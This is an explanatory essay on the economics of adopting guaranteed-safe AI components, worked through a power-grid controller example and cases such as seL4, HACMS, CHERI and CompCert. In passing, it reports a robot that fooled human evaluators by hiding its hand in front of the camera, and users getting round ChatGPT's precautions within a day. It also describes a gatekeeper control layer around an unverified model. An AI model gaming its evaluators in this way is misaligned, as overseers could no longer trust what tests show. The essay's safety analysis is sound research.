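# Adoption of guaranteed-safe AI components when ordinary AI systems seem safe enough

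## What guaranteed-safe components are and where their costs come from

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a system comes with a proof of, or a numerical bound on, how likely it is to cause a specified harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Most AI in use today carries no such guarantee. Developers train it, test it, add filters, release it when the results look good enough, and monitor it in use. A guarantee adds expense and development time and often reduces performance, so a company that already thinks its ordinary AI is safe enough has a reason to do without one.

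One example is a controller that balances an electricity grid. It decides which power stations, batteries and reserves run, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. A serious error would cause a blackout, so the guarantee would be an upper bound on the yearly probability of one, say one in a thousand.

### The three parts of a guarantee

On the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, three things together produce the guarantee: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

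The world model is a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings, including how power reroutes when a line trips, how demand follows the weather, and how often generators fail. It only needs to cover what bears on blackouts, and where feasible it should err on the pessimistic side. Some of the uncertainty can be given probabilities, such as the failure rate of a well-studied turbine, but nobody has a trustworthy probability for how households will react to a new tariff. The formal definition therefore lets the model return a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and the guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set.

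The safety specification is a precise statement of what the system must not bring about. "No blackouts" is too vague. Someone has to define how many homes must lose power and for how long before it counts as a blackout, and what yearly risk is tolerable. Dalrymple and colleagues want that risk level to come from collective deliberation if possible. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample specification that counts only harm that would not have happened had the AI done nothing, and caps its probability at one in ten thousand. On a power grid, that wording would exclude blackouts that a storm would have caused anyway.

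The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the controller meets the specification in the world model. If π is the controller's policy (its rule for choosing actions), m is the world model and ψ is the specification, then ψ(π, m) is a number between 0 and 1, here the probability of a blackout within the year. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the controller counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range, here from 0 to 0.001. In the strongest case, the verifier issues a proof certificate that a small, simple program can check. This makes it reasonable to let a powerful, untrusted AI search for the proof, because a wrong proof fails the check no matter who or what wrote it.

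All of this depends on how accurately the model describes the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid model works in hourly steps and has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, model error alone could add up to about 0.9 per cent of risk, nearly nine times the one in a thousand that the proof allowed.

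### How developers judge ordinary AI

Developers build ordinary AI, also called prosaic AI, by mainstream training and make it safer with further training, testing, filters and monitoring. Dalrymple simplifies two of the usual checks into rules for releasing a model. In an evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to the model, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and release it if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer releases the model if they fail. For the grid controller, the ordinary approach would mean many simulated days of operation, a team of engineers devising difficult combinations of faults, and alarms and human operators once it runs on a real grid.

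*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) arranges the field as defence in depth, so no single layer has to be perfect. The layers are risk assessment, safer development, control after deployment, and a society prepared for the failures that get through. The paper includes verification as one method among many.

A test differs from a guarantee mostly in that it covers only the conditions somebody tried. Dalrymple wants the bound to hold for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, which no finite list of tests can establish without further assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can still yield numbers. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in probably fails less than about once per million miles. But this inference assumes that conditions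 on the road stay the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

Their best-known example of testing falling short is ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it over several months, and users got around its precautions within a day of its release. This is good evidence about a general chatbot that millions of people can type anything into, but weaker evidence about a grid controller with a fixed set of inputs and a short list of permitted actions. Testers can cover much more of what will happen with such a controller, though a grid has attackers too.

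### From a drop-in part to a full architecture

Guarantees come in very different sizes, and much of the disagreement about adoption turns on which size people have in mind.

The smallest guaranteed-safe components are drop-in parts, which are verified components that replace unverified ones behind the same interface. On the grid, this might be the software that reads messages from substations, rewritten with a proof that no malformed message can crash it or take it over. Nothing else in the control room changes. A drop-in part still has all three parts of the definition, but in a much reduced form. Dalrymple and colleagues give the similar example of translating old code into a safer programming language, where the "world model" is just a set of constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can do. They also mention login systems that provably cannot admit anyone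 without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They call such tasks low-hanging fruit because the specifications are simple. Such simple specifications also cover less, so a proof about the message reader puts no bound on the probability of a blackout.

In the middle of the range sits a checked layer around an ordinary model. Dalrymple describes one design in some detail, the black-box simplex architecture, and on the grid it would work as follows:

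1. An ordinary AI model, which nobody has verified, proposes the next set of instructions to power stations and batteries.
2. Before the instructions go out, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller would still very likely be able to bring the grid back to a stable state afterwards.
3. If the check succeeds, the instructions go out. If it fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the previous step's check has already established that it can recover from here.

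Safety at each step thus depends on the step before, and the whole system is proved safe by induction. The model itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple calls this kind of checking stage a gatekeeper, and he also uses the term for a single check before deployment.

A full architecture is built around the guarantee from the start. In the workflow of the 2024 thesis, AI models help experts to write the world model and the specification, with human review of every change. Other models search for proofs, and a special training loop produces a controller that is easy to verify. Nothing goes live until the proof checks. For the grid operator this means a new control system and a new way of commissioning one. (ARIA has since moved some way towards the smaller end: the 2026 version, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, describes a toolkit with which AI agents produce formally verified artifacts.)

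### What the guarantee costs

The safety cost is everything that somebody gives up for the guarantee. Its components fall due at different times.

| Cost | On the grid | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the world model | Engineers describe lines, plants, demand and failure rates; experts audit the result | Mostly once, then upkeep as the grid changes |
| Writing the specification | Operator and regulator settle what counts as a blackout and what risk is tolerable | Mostly once, and again when the task or the rules change |
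| Finding the proof | Specialists or AI systems search for a proof that this controller meets the bound | Once per controller |
| Slower or less capable behaviour | The checker takes time and rejects some actions that were in fact safe | Throughout operation |
| Delay | The old system stays in service while audit and proof go on | At first release and at each major update |
| Re-proving after a change | A retrained model or a new kind of battery can void the old proof | At every change to something the proof relied on |

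Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees are currently very burdensome to produce, even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software, because the work requires highly specialised people. But they argue that much of the cost is incurred only once. A thorough set of tests has to be run and paid for again with each new AI system, whereas a good specification and a working verification method, once developed, should be reusable for the next system at a much lower marginal cost. On this view, guarantees cost more than testing at first but may eventually cost less.

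They argue this without measurements, and it fits some settings better than others. The argument works where the AI changes quickly and the world it acts on changes slowly. The physics of a power grid hardly changes. Its equipment changes more, and Dalrymple lists updating network models to include new rooftop solar panels among the jobs that AI might take on. A consumer product that gains features every week would need its model, specification and proofs revised at the same pace, so very little of that work would be done only once.

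Costs also depend on where a system sits on the range. With a full architecture, a retrained controller needs a new proof. With a checked layer, the proof covers only the checker and the backup, so the operator can swap in next year's model without proving anything again. The checked layer adds costs during operation instead. Whenever the checker times out, a cautious backup runs the grid, and because it is designed only to be verifiably safe, it may burn more fuel or hold more plant in reserve than the AI would. A pessimistic world model has a similar effect because it makes the checker reject actions that would have been safe.

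Performance may not have to suffer. Dalrymple's thesis aims to train a controller that has a verified bound and beats uncertified rivals on performance and resilience. If that worked, the running cost in the table would become a gain, but the costs of modelling, proof and delay would remain.

### Paying the cost or reducing it

AI safety researchers have an older name for most of this, the alignment tax. The entry *Alignment tax* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a talk he posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Rohin Shah, another researcher, noted in a comment there that Christiano applies the term to alignment, meaning whether an AI is trying to do what people want, and not to competence. The safety cost of a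 guaranteed-safe grid controller is broader because the bound on blackouts must also cover failures of competence.

According to the EA Forum entry, Christiano distinguishes between paying the tax and reducing it. Getting it paid means persuading individual actors or helping groups coordinate to pay it together. Reducing it means advancing the algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. For the grid, a rule that every operator must show a blackout bound is a way to get the tax paid, while cheaper proofs and verified parts that need no redesign are ways to reduce it.

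In the most ambitious case, the world's leading AI powers would use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems until the danger had passed. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, Dalrymple roughly estimates that they could all find this in their interest if the period lasted under 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI during that time. This high tolerance for lost value depends on the modelling assumptions and on every player valuing the removal of a shared catastrophe. A firm choosing between two grid controllers is not in that position.

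### Safe enough, and seeming safe enough

People choose between systems based on what they believe about them, so adoption of guaranteed-safe components depends on whether ordinary AI seems safe enough to whoever makes the choice. That belief can differ from how safe ordinary AI actually is, which for the grid depends on whether it causes blackouts.

An AI system can seem safe for a long time without being safe, even if no one is careless. An unverified controller with a one-in-fifty chance of causing a blackout in any year, twenty times the tolerable level, would still have about an 82 per cent chance of running for ten years without causing one. A controller that meets the one-in-a-thousand bound would have a 99 per cent chance, so an operator would expect ten years without a blackout from either.

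*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how safety work can give a false sense of security to "deployment decision-makers", the people who decide whether an AI system goes into use. A technique may make a system look well behaved without making it so. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead held its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators. Or a technique may work on today's systems but fail on more capable ones, after people have relaxed. The paper therefore suggests that Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot in a visibly misbehaving state may have been good for the world, because it alarmed people and did little harm.

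Guest and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call the dangerous valley, that arises even when a developer judges the risk correctly. The developer will hold back a very unsafe system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. At a moderate level of safety, deployment can benefit the developer but be a net loss for society, which bears most of the damage. Better information does not solve this problem. A grid operator might know its blackout risk precisely and still accept it, because the hospitals and factories that lose power bear most of the harm.

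It therefore matters who decides whether to use a guaranteed-safe component. The developer chooses whether to build the guarantee in, and is the first to pay for modelling and proof. A deploying firm turns the model into a working product and is responsible when it fails. The customer, here the grid operator, can require a guarantee or buy without one, and has to live with the slower behaviour of a guaranteed system. A regulator can refuse permission to any of them. Households have the most to lose from a blackout and usually no say in which controller runs the grid. Casper and Mindermann suggest that AI safety in general is already limited more by incentives than by methods. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

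Dalrymple's 2024 thesis presents this doubt about guaranteed-safe AI as a claim for the programme to disprove: even if developers could train systems that provably meet their specifications, "no one would really use them", because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. Some people agree with the claim, since unverified systems that seem adequate will be cheaper and arrive sooner. Others expect customers in safety-critical work to pay for a guarantee, because without one they cannot use AI for the job at all. Some hope more narrowly that small verified parts will spread on their own merits even if whole verified architectures never do. Others expect little adoption of any kind until law, liability or insurance makes going without a guarantee more expensive than having one.

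## The case that adequate unverified systems win

The sceptical case about guaranteed-safe AI is an economic argument. It allows that guarantees are possible and that everyone involved acts in good faith. Its premises are roughly these:

1. A guarantee carries a safety cost in money, delay or performance.
2. Ordinary AI that does the same job seems adequate to whoever chooses the system.
3. Buyers can see price and performance, but they cannot see the accidents that a guarantee would have prevented.
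4. When accidents do happen, other people bear part of the harm.

The conclusion is that buyers will decline guarantees and that developers, who can see this coming, will mostly not offer them.

This case rests mainly on the cost of guaranteed safety and the apparent adequacy of ordinary AI. A buyer who thinks a guarantee would prevent almost no harm has no reason to pay for it. Because avoided accidents are invisible, that belief can last even when it is wrong. Even a buyer who judges the risk accurately may decline, because others bear part of the harm.

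The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann makes a similar argument about software in general. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the expected cost of bugs in most systems is lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would eliminate them. He suggests that this is partly because users bear the cost of bugs and developers do not, but he thinks proof would have been too hard and expensive even for a developer who bore all of it. He gives figures for the labour of proof and none for the cost of bugs, so this is an informed judgement more than a measurement. Industry practice fits it, though. Formal methods are uncommon, he notes, even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft. (He also expects AI to make proof much cheaper soon.)

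Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed a verification programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, agree in *The HACMS program* (2017) that most software does not need verification. They also expect full proofs of correctness to remain prohibitively expensive in some sectors, such as web entertainment, unless regulation, liability or insurance makes them necessary.

### When a guarantee is worth its cost

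A simple rule helps to locate the disagreement. A buyer who cares only about expected costs should adopt a guarantee when

s × Δp × L + b > c

L is the total loss if the system fails, and s is the share of that loss the buyer bears. Δp is how much the buyer believes the guarantee would reduce the yearly probability of failure. b is the yearly value of any other benefits, such as a lower insurance premium or a contract that requires proof. c is the yearly cost of the guarantee, with one-off work spread over the years of use. A developer racing against rivals might also count a lost lead in c.

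In the grid controller example, suppose a blackout costs £50 million in all, and the operator bears 20 per cent of this in penalties and repairs while households, hospitals and factories bear the rest. The guarantee costs £200,000 a year and brings no other benefit. The operator correctly believes that the ordinary controller has a 1 per cent chance of causing a blackout in any year and that the guarantee would cut this to 0.1 per cent. This reduction is worth £450,000 a year to society but only £90,000 to the operator, who declines the guarantee because it costs more than that.

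If the ordinary controller's yearly risk is really lower, at 0.2 per cent, the guarantee removes only 0.1 percentage points.

| Yearly risk without the guarantee | Worth to society | Worth to the operator | Cost | What the operator does | What is best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £450,000 | £90,000 | £200,000 | Declines | Adopt |
| 0.2% | £50,000 | £10,000 | £200,000 | Declines | Decline |

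An operator's refusal to adopt a guaranteed-safe component can be a market failure or the right decision, depending on how risky its existing system is. Low adoption is therefore evidence of a market failure only if that risk is known, and even ten years without a blackout provide little information about it.

On these figures, the guarantee is worth buying for society once the ordinary controller's risk exceeds 0.5 per cent a year, but for the operator only once it exceeds 2.1 per cent. Between those two levels, a well-informed, rational operator will turn down a guarantee whose benefits to society exceed its cost. At a starting risk of 1 per cent, any one of three changes could reverse that decision: the operator bearing more than 44 per cent of the loss, the guarantee bringing other benefits worth more than £110,000 a year, or its cost falling below £90,000.

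Making the operator liable corrects its share of the loss, but the operator may still underestimate the risk. Suppose that the true risk is 1 per cent but the operator, after ten quiet years, believes it is 0.2 per cent. Even an operator who had to pay for the whole blackout would then expect a gain of £50,000 from the guaranteed-safe component and decline it.

The rule is also crude because it treats a rare catastrophe as a regular expense, while a cautious firm might pay more than the expected loss to avoid one. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the further a loss exceeds its assets, the smaller the share it bears. An operator with £10 million in assets bears at most 20 per cent of a £50 million loss and at most 1 per cent of a £1 billion loss.

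Δp also has to be the real reduction in risk, which can be smaller than the proof implies. In the earlier grid example, the model error of almost 0.9 percentage points a year would cancel nearly all of the benefit of cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. An operator who distrusts the world model therefore has a good reason, apart from cost, to refuse the verified component.

### Quality that buyers cannot observe

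The operator so far has known which controller has the guarantee, but buyers often cannot tell a very safe product from one whose maker merely calls it safe. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how this affects a market, using the example of second-hand cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality, so buyers offer even less.

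The same can happen with controllers. Suppose a buyer who bears the whole loss from a blackout would pay an extra £450,000 a year for a controller with the lower risk. Every maker claims to sell one, but only a third do. The buyer will therefore pay only a third of the premium, £150,000, for a controller taken on trust. A maker who spends £200,000 a year on the real guarantee loses money at that price and stops providing it. The share of safe controllers then falls, which lowers the premium buyers will offer.

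In principle, a proof certificate is an unusually good remedy for this, because the buyer can check it instead of taking the maker's word. But the buyer still has to judge whether the model resembles the grid and whether the specification covers the blackouts that matter, and few buyers have the expertise to do that.

Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler that comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of source code when translating it into instructions for a processor. In 2011 John Regehr reported that he had tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler that the proof did not cover and in the compiler's description of the hardware. In the parts the proof did cover, Regehr's team used about six years of processor time without finding the kind of error that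 they found in every other compiler. An ordinary customer could not have discovered either the bugs or the proof's benefit.

How badly this affects a market depends on the kind of failure. Fisher and colleagues observe that safety-critical industries have some idea of what random, independent faults cost them. Losses from attacks are much harder to estimate, because an intelligent adversary looks for the conditions in which the system fails. A grid operator can make a plausible estimate of the risk from a worn-out generator, but its estimate of the risk from a hostile state would be close to a guess, and a finance director may well treat that risk as zero.

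### The dangerous valley

The same arithmetic applies to the decision to deploy an AI system at all. It produces the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe, in which a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society.

Suppose that the AI controller saves the operator £300,000 a year compared with the old control system, that nobody else gains from it, and that the old system never caused blackouts. A blackout would cost the operator £10 million, so deployment pays for the operator whenever the yearly risk is below 3 per cent. A blackout would cost society as a whole £50 million, so deployment pays for society only when the risk is below 0.6 per cent. The valley is the range between 0.6 and 3 per cent, where the operator gains from deployment but society loses overall.

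When an engineer cuts the controller's risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the operator, who would not have used it before, switches it on, and society goes from no loss to an expected net loss of £200,000 a year. Guest and colleagues treat this as an example of risk compensation, in which a safety measure makes people more willing to accept the risk that remains.

If a guarantee costs £200,000 a year and cuts the controller's risk to 0.1 per cent, society comes out £50,000 ahead. But the operator expects a profit of £90,000 with the guarantee and £200,000 without it. The most worrying part of the sceptical case seems to be that ordinary safety work can improve a system just enough for its owner to want to use it. The owner then has little reason to pay for further safety, even though the public would still benefit from it.

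Guest and colleagues point out that a developer can also enter the valley by misjudging the risk. The problem can also arise with anyone else who influences the decision, including a regulator under pressure to approve something.

However, the valley is narrower when deployment also benefits people other than the developer. If the controller also saved customers £300,000 a year on their bills, society would gain from deployment at any risk below 1.2 per cent, and the 1 per cent controller would no longer be in the valley. Many AI products bring their users large benefits that the developer does not capture, and in those cases the developer may even be too cautious from society's point of view.

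### The seL4 kernel

Guaranteed-safe AI has almost no commercial record, so the nearest evidence comes from verified technologies outside AI. The seL4 operating-system kernel and the CHERI family of processors are useful cases because adopting either requires a good deal of rebuilding. They can be used to test the claims about cost and demand, but they are less informative about whether ordinary AI seems adequate, because they compete with ordinary software and chips.

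A kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privileges, so a fault in it can compromise everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it contains only the code that has to be privileged and leaves file systems, drivers and other services to programs with limited rights. Its developers, a research group in Australia, proved that its C code matches a formal specification and that a suitably configured system isolates its components from one another, except for leaks through timing.

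Kleppmann reports that, as of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, and had taken 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of C. Fisher and colleagues count two person-years to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct, and nine more to improve the methods and tools, so the proof alone took more than five times as much labour as the kernel.

Verification had little effect on speed. On the standard benchmark for microkernels, a one-way message between programs, seL4 took 227 processor cycles and an unverified competitor took 206, a gap of about 10 per cent. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020), written by seL4's developers, claims that the kernel had since become faster at passing messages than any other operating system.

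Fisher and colleagues offer a good explanation of why verified software is usually a little slower. Programmers speed up software by adding special cases for common situations, and each special case needs more proof. Verification teams therefore tend to stop when performance is good enough. On this account, verified software is slower mostly because teams choose not to do the extra proof work.

### The HACMS helicopter

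Over three 18-month phases, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether verified software could protect real vehicles. At the start, a "red team" of professional attackers spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018), the attackers could have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, or flown it anywhere.

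Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software on the helicopter's mission computer, which talks to the ground station and handles the camera:

1. They moved the existing software into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself.
2. They split the software into several isolated partitions with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the most important functions, such as communication and encryption, as small components in a safer programming language.
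4. They left the camera software as it was, on the assumption that attackers would get into it.

In the second phase, the red team received full administrator rights inside the unverified partition. After six weeks it could not break out or disrupt the vehicle's operation. In February 2017 the helicopter flew autonomously with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight. In an earlier test flight, the safety pilot had noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

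These impressive results count against any claim that verified components only work in systems designed around them from scratch. They came with some loss of features, though. After 16 months of work, the programme's quadcopter had only about 80 per cent of its satellite waypoint navigation.

HACMS is much weaker evidence about demand. DARPA and the US Air Force sponsored the research, so nobody had to justify the retrofit as a commercial purchase. Klein and colleagues conclude that systems like this can now cost less than traditional testing, but they developed the kernel, and they limit the method to systems whose security depends mainly on keeping components apart. The programme's managers hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs and that suppliers would then carry the skills over to insulin pumps and pacemakers, which suggests that they did not see enough demand already.

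### Who has adopted seL4

seL4 has been open source since 2014, so adopters pay nothing for its proof. If the price of proof were the main obstacle, uptake should have been quick.

seL4 has seen some adoption. Heiser and colleagues report that by 2020 the defence sector had approved a secure communication device built on seL4 for material classified up to secret, and that a device for connecting military networks of different classifications was under evaluation. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* also lists commercial products, including a voice system for air traffic controllers and an operating system for mission-critical connected devices. The foundation notes that many uses are not public, so the total number is hard to know.

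The carmaker NIO is an informative case because it is a private company in a competitive consumer market. In September 2024 it began mass production of the ONVO L60, a car with an operating system based on seL4. Qu (2024), who leads the team, says in *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* that the project began with two or three people and grew to about 40. A microkernel does very little on its own, so the team had to build memory management, file and network services, device handling and developer tools around it. Even one year of work by 40 people is about three times the labour of writing seL4 and proving it correct. Qu also mentions a continuing shortage of developers with microkernel experience.

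So even when the proof is already available, adopting a verified component can take a lot of work, mostly in rebuilding everything that touches it. NIO did that work, which is a counterexample to the strong claim that nobody would use such systems. It is unclear how much the proof mattered to the decision. Qu cites formal verification as an attraction, alongside seL4's record in safety-critical systems, and NIO also wanted high performance and its own operating system. Qu's figure of more than 600,000 vehicles covers the company's whole operating-system family, which had been shipping on other kernels since 2022.

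### CHERI processors

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a redesign of the processor by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International. Many attacks make a program read or write memory it should not touch. CHERI attaches limits to pointers, the values programs use to locate things in memory, and the processor blocks any access outside those limits. Arm built a prototype, the Morello board, whose instruction set has formally verified security properties, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog.

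CHERI's benefits look substantial. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) to study why firms might or might not adopt CHERI. The study credits the technology with addressing up to 70 per cent of currently known common vulnerabilities. The researchers interviewed people from 18 companies and ran a survey. The interviews are the better evidence, because the survey drew only 22 valid responses, partly through channels close to the CHERI programme.

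Estimates of the burden of adopting CHERI are harder to reconcile. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder, tells potential adopters that developers can use CHERI without learning a new language or extensively rewriting existing code (UKRI, 2025). According to DSIT's research, older C and C++ programs would need minimal changes, and CHERI should avoid the running overhead of safety checks in software. For telecoms equipment, the same research rates recompiling for CHERI as less effort than moving to Rust, a memory-safe programming language.

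Yet according to the same research, programs need rewriting before users get the full benefit, and the cost of updating phone software is a significant barrier. It also lists porting effort among the topics that still needed study in 2024. These findings may be compatible, because one program might need very few changes, while an operating system, its tools and the thousands of applications that depend on it must all be ported together.

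The prospects differ a lot by sector:

| Sector | Prospect for CHERI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets | Low in the near term | CHERI competes for chip space with features that customers want more; mature software needs updating |
| Telecoms networks | Real benefits, slow uptake | Expensive equipment stays in service for a long time and has to earn a return |
| Cars | Some likelihood | Strong security case, but complex supply chains, varied rules and much old software |
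| Embedded and connected devices | Most likely to adopt first | Simpler, cheaper processors; new products often have no old code to carry over |
| Defence | Evidence of interest | Government can ask for secure designs when it buys |

The entry for phones comes close to directly confirming the sceptical case. Arm, Google, Apple and Microsoft all know about CHERI, but DSIT found that companies have relatively little incentive to push for it in a phone chip. The entry for embedded devices also fits the adoption rule, which favours adoption there. The researchers thought the investment might pay in industrial process control, where a successful attack can be very costly and a long-lived device needs years of security patches that CHERI could reduce. In the rule, L and b are therefore both large.

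Interviewees also described senior managers who see security as a cost and struggle to value its economic benefits. According to DSIT, consumers have not demanded more secure technology because they are largely unaware of the risks. This is some evidence for Akerlof's mechanism, although customers who do not think about security will lower the price of safe products even if they do not suspect the sellers.

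Public money has funded much of the effort. The main UK programme received £187 million from government and industry. In May 2025 DSIT announced further work to turn the research into commercial products, but a year later progress was still mostly preparatory. In *DSIT at CHERI Blossoms 2026*, Finn (2026), the department's head of cyber innovation policy, asked the industry for clear, evidence-based stories of adoption. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) reports that more than 30 organisations in energy, defence and telecoms had taken part in planning for deployment, with 15 signed letters of support. This shows some interest, but the letters are not orders.

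### Other explanations for slow uptake

Slow uptake of seL4 and CHERI is what the sceptical case predicts. Several other things would also produce it.

Many potential buyers of CHERI had few products to buy. DSIT describes a circular problem in which hardware makers will not produce chips that have no software, and software developers will not write for chips that do not exist. *CHERI Adoption*, an assessment by the CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, still lists limited production silicon, fragmented tools, missing skills and gaps in certification as barriers in 2026. It also lists limited commercial demand, but demand is hard to judge when the product is barely available. A firm might be willing to pay for CHERI once others have built the surrounding software, but unwilling to go first.

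Slow replacement is another possibility. A telecoms company that keeps its equipment for many years may want CHERI and still not install it this decade. Skills are also scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts worldwide, and Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people can write proofs like seL4's. This shortage raises c, which is consistent with the sceptical case, but training could relieve it without any change in how much buyers care about safety.

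Some firms may also have chosen a different protection, such as Rust, which prevents many of the same memory errors, or Intel's own hardware security features. A company that rewrites its code in Rust has decided that its old software was not adequate, so it would be wrong to count that company as satisfied with unverified systems.

In some cases the buyers may be right. A phone maker that turns down CHERI might be imposing large losses on its customers, or it might have correctly judged that other defences already stop most of the attacks. The adoption figures don't show which is true. Finding out would require estimating the losses that remain under the existing defences, including those that fall on customers, and comparing them with the cost of switching to CHERI.

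The comparison with AI is also imperfect. AI developers replace their models far more often than telecoms companies replace their equipment, so long replacement cycles are less of an excuse for them. But each new model could invalidate an existing proof. Isolation between programs is also much easier to specify than the absence of blackouts. A full guaranteed-safe architecture for the grid would need a world model, which neither seL4 nor CHERI needed, so it would probably cost more than they did.

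## The case that safety-critical customers will pay for guarantees

People who expect safety-critical customers to pay for guarantees compare guaranteed-safe AI with the engineers, spreadsheets and wide safety margins those customers use now. Sceptics compare it with ordinary AI that does the same job for less. In the supporters' view, those who run electricity grids, medicine supply chains, clinical trials and aircraft cannot hand important decisions to ordinary AI at any price, because it is too unreliable. The cost of a guarantee would therefore be the cost of entering a market that is now closed to AI.

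In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple expects guarantees to unlock AI for commercial work in which reliability is key, as opposed to entertainment, media, advertising and sales. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* makes the same argument for power grids. AI could catch signs of an impending blackout within milliseconds, but it might fail to check a critical condition or pursue the wrong objective in an unforeseen situation, so "probably safe" is not good enough.

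*ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on flexible electricity use at the edges of the grid, says that a lack of safety guarantees prevents grid operators from adopting multi-agent reinforcement learning. In this technique, many AI agents learn by trial and error to coordinate with one another. The project cites an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could save $270 billion in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040.

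### When ordinary AI is not an option

In the dangerous-valley example, the grid operator expected to gain £200,000 a year from the ordinary controller and £90,000 from the guaranteed one, after paying £200,000 for the guarantee. The operator could also have the AI only propose actions and an engineer approve each one. Suppose this review costs £150,000 a year and reduces the risk as much as the guarantee does.

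| What the operator uses | Expected yearly gain to the operator |
|---|---|
| The existing control system | £0 |
| Ordinary AI acting alone | £200,000 |
| Ordinary AI with an engineer approving each action | £140,000 |
| Guaranteed AI acting alone | £90,000 |

An operator who is free to choose will use ordinary AI and let it act alone. But if the operator's board bars unverified AI from the controls, even with an engineer watching, the operator can either gain £90,000 by buying the guarantee or gain nothing. It therefore buys the guarantee, even though neither the technology nor its price has changed.

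If the board would accept an engineer's approval, the guarantee is again the worse choice on these figures, unless the review costs more than £200,000 a year or no engineer could do it, for example because the controller has to act within milliseconds. The view therefore depends on there being customers who distrust AI and for whom human approval is too slow, too expensive or too unreliable.

That distrust may not last, either. If ordinary AI improves, or the board gets used to it, the operator can start using it without a guarantee. A supplier who had spent years on a world model of the grid would then have to compete with unverified controllers.

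### CompCert and what a proof permits

CompCert, a compiler proven to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates, is a good precedent for a guarantee that improves performance.

Most compilers optimise programs to run faster. They might keep a value in the processor's fast registers instead of fetching it from memory each time, or drop a calculation whose result nothing uses. The machine instructions then no longer resemble the source code line by line. Developers of highly critical software, such as flight controls, have to show that the instructions do what the source code says, and optimisation makes this harder. An optimiser can also introduce errors. These developers often switch optimisation off and accept slower code that reviewers can trace back to the source.

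A proof is another way to establish that the compiled instructions match the source. CompCert's proof covers its optimisations, so a developer can switch them on without losing that assurance. This only helps if the authority that certifies the aircraft accepts the proof as evidence.

The gain can matter a great deal in a control program, which must finish its work within a fixed time even in the worst case. Suppose a flight computer has 10 milliseconds for each cycle, and the unoptimised program can take up to 9.5. A new safety function that needs another millisecond does not fit. If optimisation cuts the worst case to 8.5 milliseconds, the function fits and the manufacturer avoids buying a faster processor. In the adoption rule, this saving counts towards b, the benefits other than a lower risk of failure. It could justify the proof even to a manufacturer who had never known a compiler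 to cause an accident.

The same reasoning could apply to power grids. AI Frontiers describes how operators guard against blackouts with conservative margins, including backup plants that run continuously at partial output. A controller with a proven bound on blackouts might let an operator run less of this reserve. The controller might still be more cautious than an unverified AI, but in a closed market the operator compares it with today's margins.

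CompCert had two advantages that a guaranteed grid controller would lack, though. It took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, according to ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, but the proof is about the compiler, so it serves every program compiled with it. A proof about one grid is much less useful to the operator of another. CompCert's proof also relies on descriptions of a programming language and a processor, which people designed and documented, and even then the hardware description contained bugs. A model of how households and weather affect a grid would be harder to get right.

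### The applications ARIA looked for

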